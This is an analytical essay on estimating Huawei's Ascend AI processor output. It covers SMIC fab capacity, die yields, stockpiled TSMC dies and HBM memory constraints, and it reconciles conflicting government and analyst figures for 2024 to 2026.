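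In September 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month on its advanced processes (7-nanometre class and below) by the end of the year. Suppose SMIC uses 5 per cent of them, or 2,250 wafers a month, for Ascends. At 80 dies per wafer, that makes 180,000 dies a month. If the yield is 40 per cent, 72,000 of them work, or about 0.9 million a year. At two dies per 910C, Huawei could turn these into 324,000 910Cs a year if 75 per cent survived packaging, the share CSIS's industry sources gave.

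If SMIC used all its capacity for Ascends, the same yield would produce about 17 million good dies a year. The gap between 0.9 million and 17 million comes entirely from the share of capacity that goes to Ascends, which outsiders know very little about.

The formula can also help catch mistakes. Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC needed at most 20,000 wafers a month to produce "millions of Ascend die per month". But 20,000 wafers carry only about 1.6 million dies, and at a 40 per cent yield only 640,000 of those would work. Patel and colleagues probably meant millions per year, since 20,000 wafers a month would provide about 7.7 million good dies in twelve months. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* drew on their article, and the copy on 3DTested gives the figure as several million chips "annually".

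### Which inputs has anyone measured?

| Input | Value in the example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per processor | 2 (910C) | Huawei's technical paper |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | calculated from the die's area |
| Wafers per month | 45,000 | an outside firm's estimate |
| Share given to Ascend | 5% | a guess |
| Die yield | 40% | unnamed sources in the press |
| Assembly yield | 75% | unnamed industry sources |

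Analysts can estimate how many wafers a fab can make by counting its lithography machines. In September 2023 Patel and colleagues heard that SMIC's first 7-nanometre fab would have 15 advanced lithography machines by mid-2024. ASML claims that its latest model can print 330 layers an hour. Patel and colleagues halved that to 165 and assumed that each wafer needed 60 layers from these machines. If the 15 machines never stopped, they would print about 1.8 million layers in a 30-day month, enough for 29,700 wafers, which Patel and colleagues rounded to 30,000.

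Small changes in these assumptions have large effects. There were rumours in China that the fab would reach 50,000 wafers a month. The same 15 machines could do that if each wafer needed only 50 layers and each machine printed about 230 layers an hour, still well below the rate ASML claims. SMIC had "well over 30" such machines in total, and nobody outside the company could be sure how many it would use for 7-nanometre chips.

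An estimate may be too low if it leaves out some of the fabs involved. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC fabs joined by an overhead track that can carry wafers between them. The first makes advanced chips and is on the Entity List, while the second can import equipment more freely because it officially makes only older types of chips. If wafers go to the second fab for some processing steps, a count of the machines in the first understates its capacity. Huawei is also building its own fabs, so an estimate that covers only SMIC will miss their output.

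The wafer count is one of the better inputs. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month that year. Five months later they called 45,000, only about a tenth lower, a conservative estimate.

The share given to Ascend is much harder to estimate, because SMIC can change it from month to month. Phone processors compete for the same wafers. With CSIS's figure of 550 phone dies per wafer and a 50 per cent yield, 20 million phones a year would take about 6,000 wafers a month. One good Ascend die uses as much capacity as eight or nine good phone chips. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that SMIC gave Ascend a relatively low share because phone chips made better business sense.

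Political decisions can also change the share of SMIC's capacity that goes to AI chips. A December 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first. Foreign foundries affect the share too. Patel and colleagues point out that Oppo and Xiaomi have their phone processors made at TSMC, which leaves more of SMIC's wafers for AI chips.

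### What do the published yields describe?

Press reports of Ascend yields range from 20 to 50 per cent. In late 2024 TrendForce relayed a report that attributed both the 910C and the 910B to SMIC and put their yields at about 20 and 50 per cent respectively. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40 per cent, up from 20 a year earlier, according to TrendForce (2025). Later that year the bank Mizuho estimated SMIC's yield at about 30 per cent, according to Wccftech's *Huawei will likely sell over 700,000 units*.

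The figures of 20 per cent for the 910C and 50 per cent for the 910B cannot both be die yields, because the two processors use the same die. They would be consistent if the 910C's figure counted whole processors, each assembled from two untested dies. At a 50 per cent die yield, two dies picked at random would both work a quarter of the time, and packaging losses would reduce that to about 19 per cent. But packagers normally test dies first to avoid wasting good ones, so this may not be the explanation. In any case, an analyst who used 20 per cent as the die yield and then deducted packaging losses would count some losses twice.

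It's also unclear who made these dies. DIGITIMES linked the Financial Times' 40 per cent to SMIC's N+2 process, but Patel and colleagues reported two months later that every 910B and 910C acquired for examination had TSMC dies. If the 40 per cent came from the processors Huawei was actually assembling, it may have largely reflected how well a Chinese company packaged TSMC dies. The reported improvement "from 20 a year earlier" is also odd because, according to the same Financial Times report, Huawei made no 910Cs in 2024. The earlier figure must therefore have come from trial runs or from the 910B.

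Packaging or memory, rather than low yields, may have delayed Huawei's deliveries to customers such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which had ordered more than 100,000 910Bs. A late-2024 report that TrendForce relayed attributed the delays to low yields, but that cause was less likely if Huawei already held a large stock of TSMC dies by then.

Even a yield from SMIC may not apply to the Ascend. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) notes that companies typically quote yields for a standardised test chip. Yields can also differ widely between foundries at the same stage. The paper cites reported starting yields of 10 to 20 per cent for Samsung's first 3-nanometre process and 60 to 80 per cent for TSMC's.

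Published inputs allow a wide range of estimates. If SMIC produced 45,000 wafers a month, used 5 per cent of them for Ascend and had a yield of 20 per cent, it would make 432,000 good Ascend dies a year. With 20,000 wafers a month for Ascend and a yield of 50 per cent, it would make 9.6 million, or 22 times as many. Neither figure includes dies from abroad.

### Adding stored dies and memory

The simple formula assumes that every die comes from a Chinese fab during the period in question and that Huawei has enough memory for all of them. A fuller version drops both assumptions:

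processors = *p* × the smaller of (*F* + *S*) / *n* and *M* / *m*

*F* is the number of good dies that Chinese fabs make in the period, and *S* is the number that Huawei takes from its die stock. *M* is the number of high-bandwidth memory stacks available, and *m* is the number each processor needs, which is eight for a 910C.

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but they projected that Huawei would ship only 805,000 Ascends because it would not have the memory for more.

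Huawei's stock of TSMC dies also means that shipments no longer indicate how much SMIC is making. Patel and colleagues counted 507,000 Ascends for 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025. With assembly losses, these would need about 2.6 million dies, fewer than the 2.9 million that Patel and colleagues attribute to TSMC. By their figures, Huawei could have built every Ascend of both years without any dies from SMIC.

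Huawei almost certainly used some SMIC dies, but its Ascend shipments would have been the same whether SMIC made very few or made millions that went into storage. To work out SMIC's output from the number of Ascends sold, an analyst would need to know how many dies Huawei had in stock at the start and end of the year.

### Two opposite errors

Analysts who don't know that Huawei has foreign-made dies will underestimate how many processors it has if they base their estimate on Chinese fab capacity. If they instead use the number of Ascends on the market to estimate SMIC's production, they will overestimate it, because they will attribute the foreign dies to SMIC.

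If TSMC made a share *f* of the dies, an estimate based on a correct count of SMIC's dies understates the number of Ascends by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Attributing every Ascend to SMIC overstates SMIC's output by the same factor. The table applies this to the 507,000 Ascends of 2024, assuming for simplicity that no processor mixes dies from both foundries and that TSMC's share is the same for both models.

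| TSMC's share of the dies | Ascends with SMIC dies | Size of either error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 254,000 | 2 times |
| 75% | 127,000 | 4 times |
| 90% | 51,000 | 10 times |

If the "vast majority" that Patel and colleagues credited to TSMC was at least nine in ten, either error could be tenfold or more. It could be even larger for the first half of 2024. Tom's Hardware concluded that SMIC had apparently made no AI processors for Huawei "until fairly recently", and the 3DTested copy dates the start of SMIC's ramp-up to the third quarter of 2024. If that is right, practically all the 910Bs sold before then contained TSMC dies, so those sales provide no information about SMIC.

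Crediting TSMC's dies to SMIC can also distort the estimate of SMIC's yield. The Ascends of 2024 needed about 660,000 good dies after assembly losses. Suppose an analyst thought SMIC had made all of them from 1,000 wafers a month. Those wafers carry 960,000 dies a year, so the yield would appear to be 69 per cent. That would be remarkable for SMIC, and the analyst might well use it in forecasts for later years.

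### Estimates from before the discovery

*Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, December 2023), a guide for people forecasting China's chip output, is a clear example of reasoning forward from Chinese production. It said that Chinese designers had relied on foreign foundries for their best AI chips, "an avenue that has been shut off since October 2022". It then listed the inputs that mattered, such as equipment, materials, skilled staff and subsidies, but did not include dies from a foreign foundry.

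This was a reasonable reading of the law, and the forecasting questions were explicitly about what China could make itself. But Grunewald and Phenicie wanted the answers partly to predict how capable Chinese AI systems would become, which depends on all the processors Chinese companies have. Moolenaar wrote in a 2026 letter that Sophgo placed its orders in 2023 and 2024. If he is right, TSMC was making the dies around the time the guide described this route as closed.

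The 2023 estimate by Patel and colleagues had a similar gap. They calculated that 30,000 wafers a month could provide more than 10 million dies a year of the size used in Nvidia's H100, even if only half of them worked. The arithmetic is sound. About 63 dies of that size (814 square millimetres) fit on a wafer, which gives 11 million working dies a year. But this assumes that the fab makes nothing else, and they thought SMIC needed about two more years before it could make large AI dies. On that timetable, Huawei would have had very few new Ascends to ship in 2024, but it shipped about half a million.

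By mid-2024, SemiAnalysis had a good idea of how many Ascend chips there were, but it was wrong about who had made them. In July, the Financial Times' *Nvidia to make $12bn from AI chips in China this year* quoted SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel as estimating that Huawei would sell about 550,000 chips, only 8 per cent above the 507,000 that the firm settled on a year later.

On 28 October 2024, a few days after the first reports of the TSMC die, *Fab Whack-A-Mole* acknowledged that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of advanced wafers from TSMC through Sophgo and other companies, but called this "relatively low volume" next to the 910Bs made in China. It said SMIC had run tens of thousands of wafers of the Ascend's main die.

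The source of the figure for SMIC is unclear, but attributing every Ascend to SMIC would give about the same number. At a 40 per cent yield, the 660,000 dies needed for 2024 would take about 20,600 wafers. Less than six months later, SemiAnalysis reversed its view and put TSMC's contribution at 2.9 million dies, which at a 70 per cent yield would take about 52,000 wafers rather than "thousands".

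SemiAnalysis therefore made a large mistake about SMIC despite counting processors accurately. The discovery barely changed its estimate of total Ascend sales but radically changed its view of where the dies came from. Conversely, an analyst might estimate SMIC's output perfectly and still be badly wrong about how much computing power China has.

### How many Ascends did Huawei make in 2024?

The main alternative to 507,000 comes from the Financial Times, which reported in February 2025 that Huawei had made 200,000 910Bs and no 910Cs in 2024. It also reported that Huawei planned to make 300,000 910Bs and 100,000 910Cs in 2025.

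The two figures for 2024 differ by a factor of 2.5. The Financial Times counted production and Patel and colleagues counted shipments, so Huawei could have shipped some processors that it had made in 2023, but probably not 300,000 of them. The newspaper's sources may have known only about processors with SMIC dies, since its report seems to have treated Ascend as an SMIC product. If so, SMIC would have made the dies for about 40 per cent of the processors, which is hard to reconcile with Patel and colleagues' statement that TSMC made the "vast majority".

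The choice affects comparisons with Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* compared the 200,000 with the roughly one million Nvidia processors that reached China legally in 2024. By that estimate, Huawei supplied about one processor for every five from Nvidia, but the ratio rises to about one for every two if the Ascend count is 507,000.

### 200,000 or 805,000 in 2025?

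The widest dispute is over 2025 and began in Congress on 4 June, when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, appeared before a Senate subcommittee. Senator Chris Coons asked how many advanced chips China would make that year and mentioned a Financial Times figure of fewer than 400,000. Lutnick replied that it was "probably closer to 200,000", according to Rev's *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*. The exchange was imprecise about units. Less than a minute earlier, Lutnick had also used 200,000 for the number of wafers made in the United States, correcting himself from "chips" to "wafers".

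Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, made a more careful statement eight days later at a House hearing (House of Representatives, *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget*, 2025). *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* (Zafar) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Bill Huizenga, asked whether 200,000 was the government's formal projection and whether it covered all Chinese AI chips or only Huawei's. Kessler said that Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He warned against taking comfort from this, because China was catching up quickly.

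Others soon changed what the number meant. Nimitz Tech's summary of the hearing, *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025), presented it as China's total expected output. In August, a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) described it as the number of Ascends that Huawei could "indigenously manufacture". Kessler's quoted sentence does not restrict the number to indigenous manufacture.

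Patel and colleagues rejected the figure in September as "significantly off the mark" and projected 805,000 units, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Later estimates of the total were much closer to theirs.

| Year | Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Financial Times, July 2024 | 550,000 | Dylan Patel's forecast of sales |
| 2024 | DIGITIMES, citing the Financial Times | 200,000 | 910Bs produced |
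| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | Ascends shipped |
| 2025 | DIGITIMES, citing the Financial Times | 400,000 | Huawei's plan in February |
| 2025 | Zafar, citing Kessler | 200,000 or fewer | Ascend production capacity |
| 2025 | Wccftech, citing Mizuho | more than 700,000 | units of the Ascend 910 series |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Ascends shipped (projection) |

After 2025 ended, the market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 AI chips shipped by Huawei that year, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* calls the units in the same data accelerator cards, so the count may include some of Huawei's smaller chips. Epoch AI put Ascend production for 2025 at 800,000, but it uses SemiAnalysis's figures elsewhere and may not have reached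 this one independently.

IDC's count is the best evidence on the total. Even if it includes some smaller chips, Huawei very probably shipped far more than 200,000 Ascends in 2025. Kessler's estimate was much too low as a figure for everything Huawei could make.

### How much of the dispute comes from counting different things?

If Kessler meant only processors with Chinese-made dies, as the August letter assumes, his figure and the 805,000 can both be right. Huawei would have built 200,000 Ascends with SMIC dies and the other 605,000 with TSMC dies. Given the model mix that Patel and colleagues projected and the usual assembly losses, the 605,000 would have used about 1.4 million TSMC dies. The 2024 Ascends would have used at most another 0.7 million. The total would then be at most about 2.1 million, which is below 2.9 million and close to the "more than 2 million" that government officials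 gave CSIS.

That would be a neat solution, and the US government knew about the TSMC dies by June 2025. Huizenga later said that the TSMC components Huawei obtained in 2024 were enough for 1.5 million of its best chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*. If Kessler believed Huawei had dies for more than a million processors, his estimate that it could make only 200,000 probably either left those dies out or assumed that packaging or memory would limit production.

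But this reading makes the disagreement about SMIC larger. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's dies alone to be enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, which would take about 2.5 million dies. The government's 200,000 processors would need 200,000 to 400,000 dies, depending on the model. The two estimates of SMIC's output would then differ by a factor of at least six, compared with four for the total number of Ascends.

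The capacity formula cannot decide between them. At a yield of 40 per cent and with the usual assembly losses, 200,000 910Cs would need about 1,400 wafers a month, or 3 per cent of SMIC's 45,000. The 805,000 Ascends would need about 5,000 a month, or 11 per cent. Either share is believable. (The 45,000 is a year-end figure, so the true percentages for 2025 as a whole would be somewhat higher.)

Estimates with similar totals also disagree about the mix of models. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, less than half of what Patel and colleagues projected. If Huawei shipped 805,000 Ascends in total, they would contain about 1.5 million dies under Patel and colleagues' mix, but about 1.1 million under the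 mix implied by Bloomberg's figure. Estimates that agree on the number of processors can therefore differ by about a third in the amount of silicon, and so in computing power.

### What is the method good for?

A capacity-based estimate is most useful for judging what China could keep producing without foreign dies, and for that purpose it is correct to leave out TSMC's dies. TSMC stopped making the Ascend die in October 2024, so Huawei's stock can only shrink. Once it is gone, Huawei cannot make more processors than Chinese fabs supply dies for, however many Ascends it shipped in earlier years.

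Fab capacity sets only a loose limit on Ascend output, however, which helps explain why nobody spotted the TSMC dies this way. Output would have looked suspicious only if it had exceeded the most SMIC could have made. At 30,000 wafers a month and a 40 per cent yield, SMIC could have made 11.5 million good Ascend dies in 2024, about 17 times as many as Huawei needed. SMIC would have fallen short only at a very low yield. At 2 per cent, roughly the defect-free yield implied by CSIS's 2023 figure for SMIC, the entire fab would have produced 576,000 dies, slightly fewer than Huawei needed for its 2024 Ascends.

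Teardowns can tighten the estimate considerably. If ten randomly chosen Ascends from 2024 had all contained TSMC dies, the upper bound on SMIC's share would be 26 per cent, or about 170,000 of the 660,000 dies used that year. SMIC could have made that many from about 450 wafers a month at a 40 per cent yield. The samples would not cover SMIC dies still in storage. Repeating the teardowns every few months on newly made processors would show when SMIC took over from TSMC.

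In its December letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP used a teardown in much this way. US officials had reportedly estimated that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, and the committee objected that the 910C's critical parts had come from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. That is a fair reason not to treat past 910C output as proof of what Chinese factories can do. But the committee went too far in doubting whether China could produce the 910C "at all", because finding TSMC dies in a few processors doesn't show that SMIC made no 910C dies.

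Analysts also need to update the formula when the design changes. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with 665 for those in the 910C, so about 143 fit on a wafer instead of 80. At the defect density that Patel and colleagues reported for SMIC in 2023, 57 per cent of the smaller dies would be free of defects, compared with 39 per cent of the larger ones. Each wafer would then provide defect-free dies for about 41 Ascend 950 processors, compared with 16 for the 910C. An analyst who kept using the 910C's numbers would underestimate how many processors SMIC's wafers can supply by a factor of about 2.6, even with the right capacity and share and no foreign dies.

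## What limits Huawei's output once the TSMC dies are used up?

High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's best processors. Patel and colleagues predicted this in September 2025, and by November 2026 Huawei was reportedly asking some customers to find the memory themselves. Patel and colleagues also predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025, but this was probably wrong because Huawei released a processor that does not need high-bandwidth memory.

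### The forecast of September 2025

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up its TSMC dies within nine months, by about June 2026, but did not think this would limit its output. They forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that a modest share of it would supply all the dies Huawei could use. But they expected China to run out of foreign HBM around the end of 2025, after which Huawei would depend on what Chinese companies could make.

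Their forecast for 2026 is imprecise, and it assumes that nobody smuggles memory into China. They wrote that Huawei could not make "even 1 million" Ascends without more foreign memory, and also that China would make fewer than the 805,000 they projected for 2025. They estimated that Chinese memory production would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs if it had enough memory for every die.

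The Chinese government's requests in trade talks fit this view. According to Patel and colleagues, it asked the US to relax controls on HBM but not on lithography machines or access to TSMC. Memory may have been the more urgent shortage, though the negotiators may have asked only for what they thought they could get.

### Four memory stacks for every die

The US announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and gave companies until 31 December to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, including 11.4 million from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of those between the announcement and the deadline. It had failed to win much business from Western makers of AI processors, so it sold to Chinese customers, who passed the memory on to Huawei.

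Patel and colleagues describe the controls as covering memory more advanced than HBM2E, the type found in the 910C. Samsung would then have had little reason to hurry, since Epoch AI describes the Samsung stock as largely HBM2E. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes a ban on all HBM exported on its own, which better explains the rush.

Each die needs four memory stacks, whether it goes into a 910B or a 910C, so the 2.9 million dies attributed to TSMC would need 11.6 million stacks. The 1.4 million stacks left in the stockpile would be enough for 350,000 more dies. By these figures, Huawei would have needed new memory for nearly every die that SMIC added.

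Thirteen million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, the figure Patel and colleagues give, only if every package works. If 75 per cent survive assembly, as CSIS's industry sources said, the number falls to 1.2 million.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had 2.8 million memory stacks left at the start of 2026, enough for another 280,000 910Cs. It assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the memory, or 10.4 million stacks. Huawei then made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, which took 7.6 million stacks if one package in five failed.

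This remainder depends heavily on the starting figure. If China had obtained 11 million stacks instead of 13 million, the same calculation would leave enough for only 120,000 Ascend 910Cs. Both analyses use the 13 million figure, and neither gives a second source for it.

### Smuggled memory

Stan explains that once HBM is attached to a processor, US export rules classify the package by the processor's performance, regardless of the memory. A dealer can therefore attach valuable memory to a nearly useless processor and export the package as a weak chip.

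Patel and colleagues had accused CoAsia Electronics and Faraday of such a trade. Epoch AI calls the two companies Samsung distributors and uses their monthly revenue to estimate how much memory they sold. It treats revenue above the usual level as income from smuggling, divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and gives Huawei 80 per cent of the result. This adds memory for about 150,000 processors from 2025 and 80,000 from 2026. Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative", and a distributor's revenue could rise for other reasons.

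According to Stan, The Information described a similar trade in November 2026. One smuggler runs a chip design firm whose processors are too weak for any data centre to buy. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them. The packages go to Hong Kong, and couriers carry them into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops there heat the packages until the solder softens, lift off the memory and throw the processors away. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp.

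TechRadar pointed out that the report relied heavily on anonymous dealers and gave no shipment volumes. The report cited a broker in Shenzhen who said that a unit of HBM3E, a newer type of HBM, cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in an Ascend 950DT, Huawei's newest processor with HBM, would cost about $16,000. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the whole processor.

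The higher price also casts doubt on the estimate for 2026. At $15 per gigabyte, a 24-gigabyte stack costs $360, which fits the broker's price for late 2025. If the distributors were charging close to $4,000 a stack in 2026, the same revenue would mean about a tenth as much memory. But the broker quoted a price at the end of the smuggling route, and the distributors would be near the beginning, where prices are presumably lower.

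### How much memory can China make?

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, was processing about 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025, nearly all for ordinary memory. Making HBM requires running vertical connections through each memory die and then stacking the dies, and CXMT had not yet installed the equipment to convert its production lines for this. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs.

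Epoch AI also started from SemiAnalysis's figures, in which CXMT would devote 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and 30,000 in 2026. Multiplying 30,000 by twelve would greatly overstate 2026 production, because CXMT would reach that rate only at the end of the year. A new wafer also takes about five months to become part of a finished processor, so processors finished in 2026 contain memory from wafers started between about August 2025 and July 2026. Together, these two adjustments cut the estimate to a quarter of what the multiplication would give.

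Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of the memory made by CXMT and all of the memory made by XMC, a smaller Chinese company. That would be enough for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs.

The 240,000 figure is close to the earlier forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 processors partly by coincidence. The 950DT needs only four memory stacks, so 240,000 of them hold 960,000, less than half of what Patel and colleagues expected from CXMT. Other Chinese chip designers and assembly losses account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

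### Huawei's plan and "a few million"

Other forecasts were more optimistic. In September 2025, a Bloomberg story carried by Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. It also planned 100,000 of a newer processor with four dies. Together these would use 1.6 million dies, the total Bloomberg's sources gave, including some Huawei already had in stock.

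Whether this plan meant growth depends on which estimate for 2025 is used. Bloomberg's sources put that year's output at no more than 1 million dies, so the plan's 1.6 million would be a large increase. But its 700,000 processors would be fewer than the 805,000 that Patel and colleagues projected for 2025. Even without losses, the plan's 600,000 910Cs would also need 4.8 million memory stacks, and Epoch AI estimated that Huawei had only 2.8 million left in its stock.

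The highest estimate came from the US government. In December 2025 it decided to let Nvidia sell Chinese customers the H200, a more powerful AI processor than any of Huawei's. According to Bloomberg, officials considered estimates that Huawei's capacity to make 910Cs would rise to "a few million" in 2026. White House officials had also found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. If Huawei was about to supply China with millions of comparable processors, the US would gain little by keeping Nvidia out.

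Six months earlier, Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security had estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. The new estimate implied at least a tenfold increase in one year.

In a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 12 December, the House Select Committee on China (2025) challenged the reasoning. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote that the CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many processors as the NVL72, so its performance shows little about how much computing power China can build in total. He also cited the foreign parts TechInsights had found in the 910C, and concluded that China would now have to make those parts itself and might not be able to do so at scale. He asked for a briefing by 15 January 2026 on the evidence behind the decision.

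But the teardowns could not show how many foreign parts Huawei still had. Moolenaar wrote as if Huawei had already run out, although Patel and colleagues had expected the TSMC dies to last until mid-2026.

A simpler objection is that there was not enough memory. Three million 910Cs need 24 million memory stacks, almost twice as many as China is thought to have obtained from abroad. Dies would have been less of a problem. If 40 per cent of the dies worked and a quarter of the packages failed, three million 910Cs would take about 21,000 wafers a month, or 35 per cent of the capacity that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in 2026. An official who looked only at fab capacity could easily have arrived at "a few million". Nobody has published the officials' method, so this explanation is a guess, but Bloomberg did describe the estimate as one of production capacity.

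The estimate was far too high as a forecast of output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 430,000 910C processors in 2026, which is less than a quarter of even two million.

### The Ascend 950

The Ascend 950, Huawei's new processor for 2026, has two smaller dies and comes in two versions that differ mainly in memory. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, while the 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second.

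Huawei describes the memory in both as its own. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory used in phones, rather than HBM. One clue is a photograph, said to show a 950PR, in which the memory sits too far from the computing dies to be HBM. Another is that CXMT was already making LPDDR in large quantities when the 950PR went into production.

Slower memory is much less of a handicap when a language model processes a prompt than when it generates an answer. In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes many words at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches from memory. When it generates the answer, it has to fetch its stored parameters again for every new word. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and kept the scarce HBM for the 950DT.

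In their forecast, Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models or large-scale use. They apparently did not foresee that Huawei would build a separate processor for the part of the work where slower memory is good enough.

The 950DT's specifications hint at where its HBM comes from. Huawei lists a 96-gigabyte version and a 144-gigabyte version, both with four stacks and the same memory speed. If the smaller version were the larger one with a faulty stack, it would have 108 gigabytes and three-quarters of the memory speed. Epoch AI therefore thinks the smaller version uses eight-die memory stacks, which CXMT is more likely to be able to make than the twelve-die stacks in the larger version.

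### Output in 2026

By early December 2026, the best public figures were still projections. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascends, divided by where their memory comes from:

| Processor | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | remaining foreign stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
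| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. The two figures may not be independent, because Epoch AI took its figure of 750,000 for the 950PR from a Tom's Hardware report on Huawei's shipment plans. Both totals could largely reflect Huawei's own targets.

Statements by Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, suggest that the company may miss its planned output for 2026. In September 2026, Xu said that the supply of 950PRs was "not very big", according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026), which reproduces a Huawei press release. Large-scale supply of the 950DT would start only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If Huawei finished hardly any 950DTs in 2026 and only half the planned 950PRs, its total would be 805,000, the same number projected for 2025.

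Huawei's revenue forecast points to a higher total. Arámburo of Reuters, citing a May 2026 Financial Times report, wrote that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Dividing the 2025 revenue by 805,000 processors gives about $9,300 each. At that average price, $12 billion would buy 1.3 million processors. However, the forecast was based on orders, and Huawei may not have been able to fill them all that year.

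Huawei has also published a count of its SuperPoDs, systems that link hundreds or thousands of processors. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that customers had more than 1,000 SuperPoDs with 910Cs by September 2026. If each was a full CloudMatrix 384, a thousand of them would hold 384,000 processors, a little over half of the roughly 700,000 910Cs that SemiAnalysis's figures give for 2024 and 2025 together.

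The true number could be higher or lower. Huawei said "more than" 1,000, and some customers may have bought smaller systems. Xinhua's Korean-language report *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) gives the same count for the whole Ascend line, which would include newer systems with up to 1,024 processors each. The count also covers several years and excludes Ascends in ordinary servers, so it is too imprecise to test any of the forecasts.

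Huawei probably made more Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. But the forecast of a decline looks much more accurate if only processors with HBM are counted. Epoch AI's table lists 750,000 of these for 2026, slightly fewer than the 805,000 Ascends made in 2025. Of the 750,000, 230,000 depend on smuggled memory, which the forecast explicitly left out.

Computing power would also grow less than the number of processors in 2026, by about half compared with 86 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that an Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, an Nvidia processor from 2022, and that Huawei's whole output in 2026 will equal 880,000 H100s. These figures imply that a 910C equals about 0.8 of an H100, so the Ascends of 2025 were worth about 580,000 H100s.

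In his December letter, Moolenaar called Huawei's next design, then known as the 910D, "a step backward in capability" made on a less advanced process. Gulf News links the 910D to the processor Huawei now calls the 950DT. Moolenaar was right about its peak speed on this measure, though the 950DT has faster memory than the 910C. He was probably wrong about the process, since Epoch AI says SMIC makes the 950's dies on N+3. That process is about as dense as TSMC's N6, which is closely related to the one TSMC used for the 910C.

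### Is SMIC still a limit?

In theory, SMIC seems to have enough capacity. Making all the dies for Epoch AI's 1.5 million Ascends would take about 6,700 wafers a month if 40 per cent of the dies worked and 80 per cent of packages survived assembly. That is 11 per cent of the 60,000 that Patel and colleagues expected.

Xu's remark about the 950PR is hard to reconcile with this. The 950PR needs no HBM, and Huawei had begun mass production in March. If SMIC had dies to spare and CXMT had plenty of slower memory, the 950PR should not have been scarce six months later. Xu said that Huawei could sell no more than its suppliers produced and hoped they would expand faster, but he did not say which part was in short supply.

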